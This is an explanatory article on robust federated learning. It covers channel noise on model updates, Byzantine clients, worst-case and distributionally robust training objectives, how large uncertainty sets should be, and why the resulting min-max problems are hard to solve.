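# Robust distributed learning under adversarial or noisy local updates

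## What goes wrong when local updates are noisy or adversarial?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on the devices where people produced them. A central server sends the current model to many devices, called clients. Each client uses its own data to compute a local update, which can be a model, a change to a model or a gradient, and sends it back. The server combines these updates into the next model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, and tasks such as learning to predict the next word on a touch-screen keyboard without users' private messages leaving their phones.

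The server has no access to the data used to compute a local update, so it has little to check the update against. Robust distributed learning is the study of training methods that still work when some updates are wrong.

### One round of federated averaging

Write the model as a vector $w$ of $d$ numbers. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples, and $F_k(w)$ is the model's average loss (its average error score) on them. The goal is to minimise the weighted sum

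$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w).$$

In round $t$ the server sends $w_t$ to a random subset of clients. Each client sets $w^k = w_t$ and repeats the step $w^k \leftarrow w^k-\eta\nabla F_k(w^k)$ several times, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the client's examples, so the procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The client uploads its final $w^k$, and the server computes the average $w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}w^k$, where $n$ now counts only the participating clients' examples.

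If every client takes part and takes exactly one step on all its data, this average equals $w_t-\eta\nabla f(w_t)$, which is ordinary gradient descent on the global loss. Because communication is the scarce resource on a phone, McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps between uploads, and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. With many steps, however, the average no longer equals a gradient descent step. Averaging neural networks is also risky in general, and federated averaging relies on clients starting from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on 600 images each, the average of the two performed badly if they had started from different random weights, but better than either network alone if they had started from the same weights.

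### Some optimisation vocabulary

The gradient $\nabla F(w)$ is the vector of slopes of $F$ along each coordinate. For $F(w)=w^2$ it is $2w$, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers $F$. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, as with $w^2$, and concave if the line never goes above it, as with $-u^2$. At a stationary point, no small feasible step improves the objective to first order. Zero is a stationary point of both $w^2$ and $w^3$, but it is a minimum only of $w^2$. All stationary points of a convex function are global minima, but neural-network losses are not convex.

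The goal in a min-max problem is to find the choice whose worst outcome is as mild as possible. For example, in $\min_w \max_{|u|\le 1}(w+u)^2$, the worst $u$ for a fixed $w$ has the same sign as $w$ and gives $(|w|+1)^2$, so the best choice is $w=0$, with value 1. Training a model against the worst error instead of the average one is a problem of this form.

### Three sources of bad updates

Random errors distort some updates before they are averaged. A radio channel adds noise, and a device that rounds its numbers to save bandwidth (quantisation) adds rounding error. Some systems also add noise on purpose, to make it harder to infer a person's data from the update. These errors aren't chosen to steer the model, and they partly cancel in the average if they have zero mean and are independent across clients.

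Unrepresentative data can cause problems even when a client computes its update correctly and the channel delivers it intact. For example, one person's phone holds only that person's photos. Researchers call data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when a client's loss $F_k$ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$. Heterogeneity is the degree to which clients' data, losses and gradients differ. In *Federated Learning over Noisy Channels*, Wei and Shen (2021) measure it as the gap between the best loss that one shared model can reach and the average of the best losses that the clients could reach separately. Two equally weighted clients with losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w+1)^2$ could each reach 0 alone, but the best shared model, $w=0$, has loss 1, so the gap is 1. With many local steps, each client's model drifts towards that client's own optimum, and the average of those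 optima need not be a good shared model.

A Byzantine client may send any update, and it may know the method and coordinate with other clients. McMahan and colleagues mentioned corrupted updates as an issue for deployed systems but put them outside the scope of their work, and the plain average has no defence against them. Suppose three clients send the scalar updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, whose average is 1.0. If a fourth sends 100, the average jumps to 25.75. A client that knows the other three sum to 3 can set the average to any value $a$ by sending $4a-3$. For example, sending $-23$ makes the average $-5$. Adding honest clients only means that the attacker has to send a larger number.

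The median of the four updates is 1.05. Robust aggregators replace the average with a rule, such as the median, that limits the influence of a minority of updates. An update of 100 is easy to spot, but an update of 2.0 could come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data, and there is no way to tell which from the value alone.

### How channel noise enters the recursion

In Wei and Shen's model, client $k$ does not start round $t$ from the server's model $w_{t-1}$ but from $w_{t-1}+e_t^k$, where $e_t^k$ is downlink noise. After local training it sends $w_t^k$, and the server receives $w_t^k+n_t^k$, where $n_t^k$ is uplink noise. With $K$ equally weighted clients the new global model is

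$$w_t=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(w_t^k+n_t^k\right).$$

If the uplink noises are independent with zero mean and variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate, the products of different clients' noises vanish in expectation, and the expected squared error of the average is $d\sigma^2/K$. Averaging over a hundred clients therefore cuts the typical error by a factor of ten. The error falls faster with the number of clients when they all transmit at once and their radio signals add in the air, because noise then enters only once, in the sum. *Noise Resilient Over-The-Air Federated Learning In Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (Shaban, Shah and Prasad, 2025) gives the variance of this noise, after division by the number of clients, as $\sigma^2/(K^2p_t)$, where $p_t$ is a factor for transmission power.

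The effect of downlink noise depends on whether the clients share the error. Ang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Federated Learning with Noisy Communication*, write the model that client $j$ receives as $w+\Delta\tilde w+\Delta\tilde w_j$, where $\Delta\tilde w$ is an error already present at the server when it broadcasts and $\Delta\tilde w_j$ is client $j$'s own reception error. Independent reception errors shrink in the average, just as uplink noise does. The server's error does not shrink, however many clients there are, because they all start from the same wrong point. Any uplink noise that remains after averaging becomes a shared error in the next round, because it is part of the model the server broadcasts.

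A one-parameter example shows what happens when the noise never stops. Let every client have the loss $aw^2/2$, with its minimum at 0, and let each take one step per round and send its whole model. Then

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta a)(w_t+\bar e_t)+\bar n_t,$$

where $\bar e_t$ and $\bar n_t$ are the averaged downlink and uplink errors. Training shrinks the old error each round and the channels add fresh noise, of variance $s^2$ say. The two balance when the variance of $w$ reaches $s^2/(1-(1-\eta a)^2)$. For $\eta a=0.1$ that is about $5.3\,s^2$, so the model hovers in a neighbourhood of the solution and never settles. A smaller learning rate, the usual cure for noisy gradients, makes matters worse here: at $\eta a=0.01$ the variance is about $50\,s^2$ for the same $s^2$. The learning rate scales gradient noise down before it reaches the model, whereas noise on a transmitted model arrives at full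 strength.

### An experiment with a noisy downlink

In *Convergence of Federated Learning over a Noisy Downlink*, Mohammadi Amiri, Gündüz and colleagues compared two ways of broadcasting a model over a fading radio channel. In the analog design, the server transmits the parameters uncoded, and each device recovers the model plus its own noise. In the digital design, the server computes the difference between the current model and the devices' last estimate of it, keeps the largest 2% of the entries and quantises them. It then encodes them at a rate that even the device with the worst channel can decode, so all devices hold the same inexact model.

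The experiments used 60,000 training images of handwritten digits from MNIST and either 20 or 40 devices. The images were either spread at random or split so that each device held only two batches, each of a single digit. For every configuration, the team chose the number of local steps that gave the best accuracy. The analog broadcast at power $10^2$ clearly beat the digital one at power $10^6$, the level the digital scheme needed to send any quantised values at all, and the gap was wider when the data were skewed. Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues attribute this to devices receiving different copies of the model under the analog scheme, so that those with good channels make up for those with bad ones, while in the digital scheme the worst channel limits every device. This is consistent with the distinction between shared and separate errors, but the two designs also differ in how much of the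 model they transmit, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of that distinction.

The best number of local steps also depended on the noise. With 40 devices, skewed data and the analog downlink, four local steps were best at power 10 and three at power $10^2$. With randomly spread data at power $10^2$, five were best. Long local runs on skewed data make the devices' models diverge, while a device that receives a poor copy of the global model seems to need a few more steps before its update is useful. These are small differences on an easy task, and the team notes that randomness in the runs affects the results.

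Their theory covers the analog downlink with an error-free uplink. For strongly convex losses (those whose curvature is at least some $\mu>0$ everywhere) the bound on the excess loss does not go to zero with more rounds. It tends to

$$\frac{L(\alpha+\beta)d}{2\mu\,\sigma_{\mathrm{dl}}P},$$

where $L$ caps the curvature, $P$ is the server's power, $\sigma_{\mathrm{dl}}$ is the variance of the channel gain, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that link channel noise to errors in the model and its gradients. Doubling the power halves this remainder, and letting the power grow over the rounds removes it. It is only an upper bound, however. Devices in this scheme send back changes rather than whole models, so the downlink noise acts only through the gradients, which the learning rate scales down. For a quadratic loss and zero-mean noise, a shrinking learning rate would average the noise away.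 For other losses the average gradient over noisy copies generally differs from the gradient at the true model, and that bias stays.

### How fast signal quality has to grow

Federated averaging can avoid the error that constant power leaves behind if the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise, grows fast enough. Without channel noise, and with strongly convex losses, the expected squared distance of federated averaging from the solution falls like $1/T$ over $T$ rounds. Wei and Shen prove that this rate still holds with noise on both links if the SNR grows like $t^2$, where $t$ is the round.

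The exponent comes from the learning rate, which Wei and Shen decrease like $1/t$. The random error of SGD therefore enters each round with variance of order $1/t^2$. Channel noise that stays below that level, which they call "flying under the radar", does not change the convergence rate.

If clients send model differences instead of full models, the uplink needs only a constant SNR. A difference is the sum of a few gradient steps, so its power falls like $1/t^2$, and at a constant SNR the noise power falls at the same rate. In the theorem, the downlink SNR still has to grow on the order of $t^2$. The server has to send the whole model because clients change from round to round, and a new client without the previous model can't use a difference.

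This requires no more energy in total. For a budget $P$ over $T$ rounds, Wei and Shen set the power of round $t$ to $6Pt^2/(T(T+1)(2T+1))$. Over 500 rounds, the power stays below average until about round 289 and ends at three times the average. They tested this schedule on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10 of 100 clients active per round. The table gives final test accuracy. For model differences, "rising power" applies to the downlink only.

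| Scheme of Wei and Shen | Whole models, IID | Whole models, non-IID | Differences, IID | Differences, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 79.5% | 54.3% | 79.5% | 54.3% |
| Rising power | 78.9% | 52.1% | 78.9% | 53.2% |
| Equal power | 71.7% | 44.3% | 73.9% | 47.7% |

With whole models on non-IID data, equal power lowered accuracy by ten points, and the rising schedule recovered nearly eight of them. When all clients were active, equal-power accuracy on non-IID data fell between rounds 350 and 500, and schedules growing like $t$ or $\log t$ hardly improved on equal power. On MNIST, the gap between the two policies was only 0.6 points. The condition is sufficient, but nobody has shown here that it is necessary. The networks in the experiments are also not strongly convex, so the results support the scheduling rule but don't test the theorem. The argument also assumes zero-mean noise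 with bounded variance, and a Byzantine client's updates need not satisfy that assumption.

### Changing the protocol instead of the objective

Power control leaves the training objective unchanged, and so does the method in *Noise-Robust and Resource-Efficient ADMM-based Federated Learning* (Lari, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), which reduces the noise that each client takes in. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, gives every client its own model and pulls the models towards agreement, using a dual variable that accumulates the client's past disagreement with the global model. Working through the recursion shows that a client's next model depends on $2\tilde w_n-\tilde w_{n-1}$, where the two terms are global models received in different rounds, each with its own noise. If the noises are independent and have equal variance, this combination has $4+1=5$ times the noise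 variance of a single received model.

Lari and colleagues eliminate the dual variable and let the server compute $2w_n-w_{n-1}$ before it broadcasts, so the client receives a single vector with noise added only once. In a simulation where all 100 clients took part and communication was noisy in both directions, this lowered the error by 7 decibels, a factor of five, in line with the arithmetic above.

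The change alone fails when the server contacts only some of the clients, even 90 out of 100, because errors accumulate. In the full algorithm, RERCE-Fed, each unselected client keeps its latest model until it is next selected. This algorithm works with 4 clients per round, and with 10 it performs nearly as well as with full participation. On average, its model converges to the exact solution of the original problem, although a steady-state error around that solution remains. The evidence comes only from weighted least-squares regression on simulated data, a convex problem very different from training a neural network.

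Shaban and colleagues change both the communication protocol and the objective each client minimises. They scale the transmitted differences to suit the available power, and they add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\tilde\theta^{t-1}\|^2$ to each client's loss, where $\theta$ is the client's model and $\tilde\theta^{t-1}$ is the noisy global model it received. The penalty keeps the client's model close to the one it received. Ang and colleagues keep the ordinary exchange of models and change only the objective. They train each client against the worst noise within a fixed radius, which makes the objective a min-max problem.

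## What is the worst case that the training objective guards against?

A worst-case objective has the form

$$\min_w\max_{u\in U}L(w,u).$$

Here $u$ is something the designer can't control, and the uncertainty set $U$ contains every value of $u$ that the model has to withstand. The inner maximisation finds the worst $u$ for a fixed model $w$. In federated learning, $u$ can stand for noise on the model, the mix of clients or a change in their data. These choices lead to different models, and training against one can make the model perform worse against another.

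### Noise in a ball around the model

Ang and colleagues add the server's error and client $j$'s reception error together into one vector $\Delta_j$. Client $j$ then solves

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\Delta_j\|^2\le\sigma_{w_j}^2}F_j(w+\Delta_j),$$

and the server averages the clients' models as usual. The uncertainty set is a ball, so the method needs no knowledge of how the noise is distributed, only a limit on its length.

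*Robust Federated Learning against Model Perturbation in Edge Networks* (Jin, Xiao and Li, 2025) uses the same kind of ball, with radius $\rho$ for every client. The ball is meant to cover channel noise, rounding errors and noise added for privacy, since each amounts to adding a vector to the model. The paper also splits the objective into the ordinary loss at $w$ and the amount by which the loss can rise within distance $\rho$, called sharpness. A model at a wide, flat minimum of the loss has low sharpness, so a distorted copy of it still works. Training therefore looks for a model that tolerates noise and does not remove the noise itself.

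The alternative is to train for the average over the noise. Ang and colleagues' expectation-based problem is

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\,\|F_j(w+\Delta_j)\|^2,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2=\sigma^2+\sigma_j^2$ in each coordinate. This requires the mean and variance of the noise, and it only promises good performance on average. A single bad draw can still do a lot of damage. The worst-case version covers every error inside the ball, including a systematic one that points the same way each time, but it treats a freak error and a common one alike.

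The square in the expectation-based problem gives large losses more influence and is unrelated to noise. The norm bars have no effect because $F_j$ is a single number. Squaring does not move the minimum for one client with non-negative loss and no noise, but it can move the minimum of an average over several clients.

### The worst mix of clients

Federated averaging weights each client by its number of training examples. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) question whether the resulting mix of data matches that of the model's users, since whether a phone takes part in training depends on such things as whether it is charging and online. In their example, most of the training data come from expensive phones, and 70% of the people who use those phones are technical. Most phones in use are of another kind, and 5% of their users are technical. A model trained on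 the pooled data would therefore suit a population with a much larger share of technical people than the one that uses it.

Their agnostic objective is

$$\min_w\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\sum_{k}\lambda_kF_k(w),$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ is the set of weightings to guard against. If $\Lambda$ contains all weightings, the inner maximum is simply the largest client loss, $\max_kF_k(w)$, as Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) note in *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it.

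Mohri and colleagues prove that more data would not fix the problem with the plain average. Their proof uses one input, two possible labels and two clients of equal size. Client 1 always sees label 1, and client 2 sees each label half the time. The best predictor for the pooled data gives label 1 a probability of 3/4. Its cross-entropy loss (the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) is 0.288 on client 1 and 0.837 on client 2. The agnostic predictor gives each label a probability of 1/2 and has a loss of 0.693 on both clients. Its worst loss is lower than the pooled predictor's by $\log(2/\sqrt3)\approx0.144$, and this gap would remain with infinitely many examples.

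Guarding against the worst case also raises the average loss in this example, from 0.562 to 0.693. Client 2's labels are coin tosses, so no predictor can get its loss below 0.693. To bring client 2's loss down to that level, the agnostic predictor discards everything it could have learned about client 1, whose loss more than doubles. The objective does not distinguish between a client that the model serves badly and one whose data are simply hard to predict.

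### Data that differ from every client's data

Reweighting clients can only produce mixtures of data that some client already holds. A new phone whose camera darkens every photo is outside that set. Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning*, guard against changes of this sort by distorting the inputs. With $K$ clients and $m$ examples $(x_{ij},y_{ij})$ on client $i$, they solve

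$$\min_w\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ \max_{\|A_i-I\|_F\le\varepsilon_1,\ \|b_i\|\le\varepsilon_2}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(w;A_ix_{ij}+b_i,y_{ij}\big).$$

The matrix $A_i$ and the vector $b_i$ define an affine shift, which can change the brightness, contrast or blur of an image. The identity matrix $I$ leaves an image unchanged, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. All examples on one client undergo the same shift, just as all photos from one camera share its faults. In ordinary adversarial training, each image gets its own added perturbation.

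Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, searching for the most damaging affine shift of the test images. Their method beat federated averaging in most of the tests, by as much as 54%. Some advantage was to be expected, because the test used the same family of shifts as the training objective. More surprisingly, the method was also about as robust to separate perturbations of each image as training designed for that purpose.

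A more general approach drops the formula for the shift and limits the distance between data distributions. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability around:

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\,[c(x,x')].$$

Here $\gamma$ is a plan for moving the mass of $P$ onto $Q$, and $c(x,x')$ is the cost of moving one unit from $x$ to $x'$. Suppose a client has 100 data points and the cost is the distance moved. Shifting every point by 0.5 gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance 0.5 from the original, and so does moving a single point by 50. The uncertainty set is the ball of all distributions within distance $\varepsilon$ of the client's data.

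Affine shifts $x \mapsto Ax+b$ fit inside such balls. With the cost $\frac12\|x-x'\|^2$, Reisizadeh and colleagues show that the distance between the original and the shifted inputs is at most a constant times $\|A-I\|_F^2+\|b\|^2$. A suitable ball therefore contains the worst affine shift but may also contain worse distributions, so training against affine shifts doesn't guard against everything in the ball.

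Other measures of distance protect against other changes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, suits cases where familiar examples become more or less common. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that KL divergence ignores how far apart the examples are, so it is poor at modelling a slight shift in all of a camera's colours. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (Yashwanth, Bulusu and colleagues, 2026) reweights the examples within each client, which protects a rare group of examples on a phone, whereas the agnostic objective protects an unusual phone.

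The training objective can also guard against shifted data and an unknown mix of clients together. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon_i$ around the data of each client $i$ and allows every mixture of distributions from these balls. The expected loss is linear in the mixing weights, so the worst mixture again puts all its weight on one client. Training therefore minimises the largest of the clients' worst-case losses.

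### One example, several answers

In this example, two equally weighted clients have losses $F_1(w)=w^2/2$ and $F_2(w)=3(w-1)^2/2$. Client 1's loss is lowest at $w=0$ and client 2's at $w=1$, and client 2's loss has three times the curvature. The table gives the best $w$ under each of five objectives and each client's noise-free loss at that $w$.

| Objective | Best $w$ | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss |
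|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.750 | 0.281 | 0.094 |
| Worst client loss | 0.634 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Average loss, separate worst noise per client, radius 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.383 | 0.023 |
| Average loss, one worst noise for both clients, radius 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.281 | 0.094 |
| Worst client loss, separate worst noise, radius 0.25 | 0.701 | 0.246 | 0.134 |

The average loss is smallest at $w=0.75$, where the slopes $w$ and $3(w-1)$ cancel. Client 1 has the larger loss there, so minimising the worst client loss moves the model towards client 1's minimum until the two losses are equal, at $w=\sqrt3(1-w)$, or $w\approx0.634$.

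Separate noise moves the model the other way. The worst noise for each client pushes the model away from that client's own optimum, so client 1 experiences $w+0.25$ and client 2 experiences $w-0.25$. The average of the two worst cases is

$$\tfrac14\left[(w+0.25)^2+3(1.25-w)^2\right],$$

with its minimum at 0.875. Noise hurts a client more where its loss is steeper, and client 2's loss becomes steep three times as fast with distance from its optimum. The model therefore moves to flatten client 2's loss at client 1's expense. As a result, this form of robustness raises the larger of the two losses from 0.281 to 0.383.

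If both clients receive the same noise $\Delta$, it can't push them in opposite directions. The average loss is $0.1875+(w-0.75)^2$, which is symmetric around 0.75, so a common shift of up to 0.25 either way leaves the best choice of $w$ at 0.75. Yashwanth and colleagues describe the problems with separate and shared worst cases as "strictly different", and here the best choice of $w$ differs too. The worst-case loss with separate noise is always at least as high as with shared noise, because separate noises can all be the same. At $w=0.75$, the worst average loss is 0.4375 with separate noise and 0.25 with shared noise.

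This matters for Ang and colleagues' objective because all clients share part of the noise. Suppose the server's error and each client's own reception error can each have length up to 0.125. If the worst server error has to be the same for both clients, the best choice is $w=0.8125$. Merging the two errors into a separate ball of radius 0.25 for each client gives $w=0.875$, because the server's single error can then point in a different direction for each client.

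Training for average noise leaves the minimum at 0.75 in this example, because zero-mean noise of variance $s^2$ adds $s^2/2$ to client 1's expected loss and $3s^2/2$ to client 2's, whatever the model's parameters. Squaring the losses moves the minimum even without noise. The average of $F_1^2$ and $F_2^2$ is smallest at about 0.675, which is part of the way from 0.75 to the worst-client answer.

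The example also covers shifted data. If client 1's data consist of the number 0, client 2's data consist of the number 1, and each loss measures squared distance from the data, then moving the data by 0.25 has the same effect as moving the model by 0.25 in the opposite direction, so shifting each client's data separately also leads to 0.875.

### Messages with no limit

A Byzantine client's message need not be near anything, so no ball contains it. Researchers usually write $n$ for the number of clients and $f$ for the number that may send arbitrary messages. What matters is the average loss $F_H$ of the $n-f$ honest clients, and the forged messages don't appear in that function. They appear in the computation that produces the final model $\hat w$. The worst case is therefore a demand on the algorithm: whichever $f$ clients misbehave, and whatever they send,

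$$F_H(\hat w)-\min_wF_H(w)\le\epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$. For non-convex losses, a more realistic demand is that the gradient of $F_H$ at $\hat w$ be small.

No loss function can achieve this if the server takes a plain average. A robust aggregator's guarantee depends on $f$ and on how much the honest clients' updates differ.

The agnostic objective can increase a forger's influence. Suppose 99 honest clients have the loss $w^2/2$, and one forger behaves as though its loss were $3(w-100)^2/2$. Minimising the average loss gives $w\approx2.9$. Minimising the worst client loss gives $w\approx63.4$, and would do so even with only one honest client, because the maximum doesn't depend on how many clients share the same loss. The agnostic objective gives more weight to clients that report large losses, but a defence against forgers has to limit the influence of those clients. A server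 that combines the two therefore has to judge which large losses are genuine.

Jin and colleagues treat random noise and malicious messages separately for practical reasons. Attacks tend to come in bursts, while channel noise affects nearly all clients throughout training, so a method that looks for a few bad clients among many good ones does not work against noise. Wang and colleagues instead distinguish a client whose whole update is suspect from an honest client with some corrupted examples in its data. Their method deals only with corrupted examples.

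### How large the set should be

Where two errors add up, the size of the combined set follows from the triangle inequality. If the server's error has squared length at most $\sigma^2$ and the client's at most $\sigma_j^2$, then

$$\|\Delta\tilde w+\Delta\tilde w_j\|^2\le(\sigma+\sigma_j)^2=\sigma^2+\sigma_j^2+2\sigma\sigma_j,$$

with equality when both errors have their full length and point the same way. Ang and colleagues give $\sigma_j^2+\sigma^2$, which is too small. With $\sigma=\sigma_j=1$, the combined squared length can reach 4, and their formula allows 2. Their sum is correct for the variances of independent random errors, where the cross term averages to zero, but a worst case can't rely on errors cancelling.

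In high dimensions, a variance per coordinate and a squared radius of the same value also describe very different amounts of noise. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates has an expected squared length of $d\sigma^2$. A linear classifier for MNIST has 784 weights, one per pixel, so typical noise has length $28\sigma$. In their simulations, Ang and colleagues set the variance per coordinate to 1 in the expectation-based case and the squared radius to 1 in the worst case, but a ball of radius 1 would contain almost no draws of noise with variance 1 per coordinate.

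Enlarging the ball to contain the noise can make the objective guard against far more harm than the noise usually does. Noise of length $28\sigma$ in a random direction changes the loss, to first order, by about $\sigma$ times the length of the gradient. The worst noise of that length lies along the gradient and does 28 times as much harm. Where the loss is nearly linear, a radius of $3\sigma$ would cover the harm done by about 99.9% of random draws, even though nearly all of them fall outside the ball. A good radius for random noise therefore depends on how much harm one wants to cover, and it may be much smaller than the length of the noise. Choosing the smaller radius fails where curvature matters, because the effects of random noise then add up over all 784 directions.

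Jin and colleagues' choice of radius has another drawback. They let $\rho$ shrink like $1/\sqrt R$, where $R$ is the number of rounds, to match the convergence rate of training without perturbations. This rate therefore applies to an objective that guards against smaller perturbations in longer runs, even though channel noise doesn't weaken when training takes longer.

Many methods replace the hard limit with a penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the change from the inner objective. Liu and colleagues show that, for a fixed model, the worst distribution under the penalty is also the worst in a Wasserstein ball of some radius, but that radius depends on the model and the client. In the two-client example at $w=0.75$, subtracting $2\delta^2$ from each client's loss under a shift $\delta$ gives a worst shift of 0.25 for client 1 and $-0.75$ for client 2, so the same penalty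 guards client 2 against a shift three times as large.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tried six penalty strengths on validation data and kept the one for which the total squared size of the worst shifts came closest to 10% of the average squared size of an image. This fixes the scale of the shifts, but choosing 10% is still a judgement about how different new cameras will be.

A less arbitrary, statistical way to size Wasserstein balls is to make each one large enough to contain the client's true data distribution with high probability. Clients with few examples then get larger balls. Liu and colleagues prove that if every ball contains its client's true distribution, the set of mixtures contains the distribution of the whole population, whatever the proportions of the clients in it. But if each of 100 balls independently has a 99% chance of containing its client's distribution, the chance that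 all of them do is only 37%. Raising that to 95% requires about 99.95% for each ball, and therefore larger radii.

They therefore give a second argument for clients with similar data. If any two true distributions are within distance $\delta$ of each other, and one client's true distribution is within $\varepsilon_i-\delta$ of its data, then that client's ball of radius $\varepsilon_i$ contains every client's true distribution. Only one client has to meet this condition, so if ten clients each have an independent 50% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one does is 99.9%.

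The amount of data needed is a harder obstacle. Liu and colleagues quote a bound in which, for large enough $m$, the chance of failure depends on $N_i\varepsilon_i^{m}$, where $N_i$ is the number of examples, $\varepsilon_i$ is the radius and $m$ is the dimension of the data. Halving the radius at the same level of confidence requires $2^m$ times as many examples, or 1,024 times as many for ten-dimensional data. For images, a radius chosen this way would be too large to be useful.

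The set of client weights has a size as well. Guarding against every weighting means relying on estimates from very small samples. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* measures this with the skewness

$$\mathfrak{s}(\lambda,\bar m)=\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\bar m_k},$$

where $\bar m_k$ is client $k$'s share of all examples. The skewness is 1 if the weights equal the shares, and 100 if all the weight is on a client with 1% of the data. The variance of the estimated loss grows in proportion to it when single examples vary equally on all clients, so in the second case the estimate is as noisy as if 99% of the data were missing.

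*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that phones typically hold only a few hundred examples each, and it protects groups of clients rather than individual ones. Mohri and colleagues also recommend grouping when there are many clients. A group has more data, so its loss can be estimated more reliably, but the group's average can hide a client that the model serves badly.

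### Is worst-case training too cautious?

The usual complaint is that a model trained for the worst case performs worse in the cases that actually occur. The two-client example supports this. With separate noise of radius $r$, the best choice is $0.75+r/2$ until $r$ reaches 0.5, and it stays at 1 for any larger radius. Client 1 then has no influence on the model.

Outliers can force a radius to be this large because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a Wasserstein ball around contaminated data has to reach the clean distribution. If a sensor fault moves one of the 100 data points in the earlier client example by 50, the clean data are at distance 0.5, so the ball needs a radius of at least 0.5. But a ball of that size also contains the distribution in which all 100 points move by 0.5, so training has to guard against that shift too, even though there is no reason to expect it.

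Wang and colleagues change the shape of the set of distributions. They let the worst-case distribution start from a reweighted version of the data and add a penalty to the distance, equal to the KL divergence of the reweighting times a chosen factor. Dropping one point out of 100 then adds only $\log(100/99)\approx0.01$ times that factor, however far away the point is. A small radius can now include the clean data, but it also includes contaminated distributions, so they subtract from the loss a score that is high for suspicious examples. Someone has to supply that score. In medicine, an unusual measurement may be a faulty reading or a rare patient, and if the score is high for the rare patient, it removes the protection that the method was meant to give.

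A second reply is that minimising the average also makes an assumption, namely that future users will have the same mix of data as the training set. Mohri and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. The designer can restrict their set $\Lambda$ of possible mixes, for example by capping each client's weight at double its share of the data. This allows any compromise between the plain average and the worst client, although a narrow $\Lambda$ may leave out a group that matters.

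Sometimes the caution comes from requiring one model to serve everyone. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) treats the agnostic model as a step towards models that work for all distributions, but argues that a separate model for each client does much better. In the two-client example, separate models would give both clients a loss of 0. However, each client needs enough data to train its own model, so this approach doesn't help new users who have none.

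If the uncertainty set contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss is a certified upper bound on the loss that users will experience. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds with a stated probability for balls of suitable size. A smaller set gives a smaller upper bound, but with less confidence. The certificate requires the true inner maximum or an upper bound on it. An algorithm that searches for the worst case and stops at a merely bad one has found only a lower bound on that maximum.

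## Why can the resulting min-max problems not be solved globally?

Computing the true worst case can be intractable even for linear regression. The inner maximisation can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Many min-max methods look for a saddle point, which may not exist. Even finding a local solution, which is a weaker goal, takes exponentially many steps on some functions. A worst-case objective can have one of these difficulties without the others.

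### The worst noise can be hard to find

Suppose a server rounds every weight to a grid before broadcasting the model. Each weight then has its own error of at most half a grid step, so the uncertainty set is a box instead of a ball. For simplicity, let each error lie between $-1$ and $1$.

Finding the worst error in such a box can mean solving the max-cut problem, in which one splits the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that max-cut is NP-hard. To turn it into a noise problem, set $\Delta_i=1$ if vertex $i$ is in the first group and $\Delta_i=-1$ if it is in the second. Then $(\Delta_i-\Delta_j)^2$ is 4 for an edge between the groups and 0 for an edge within a group, so the number of edges between the groups is

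$$F(\Delta)=\frac14\sum_{(i,j)\in E}(\Delta_i-\Delta_j)^2,$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. As a sum of squares, $F$ is convex. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends, so moving each coordinate in turn to the better of its two ends never lowers $F$. The maximum over the box is therefore at a corner, and it equals the size of the largest cut.

This $F$ is an ordinary linear-regression loss. Each edge $\{i,j\}$ is a training example whose input has a 1 in position $i$, a $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and whose target is 0. The model $w=0$ fits every example. It is also the most robust model, because the worst-case loss $\phi(w)=\max_\Delta F(w+\Delta)$ is convex and has the same value at $w$ and $-w$. Yet computing its worst-case loss $\phi(0)$ is NP-hard.

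For three vertices that are all joined to one another, the largest cut has two edges, as checking all eight corners confirms. A model with 784 weights has $2^{784}$ corners to check, or about $10^{236}$. Approximating the largest cut is easier, and in 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson showed how to compute an upper bound at most about 14% above it.

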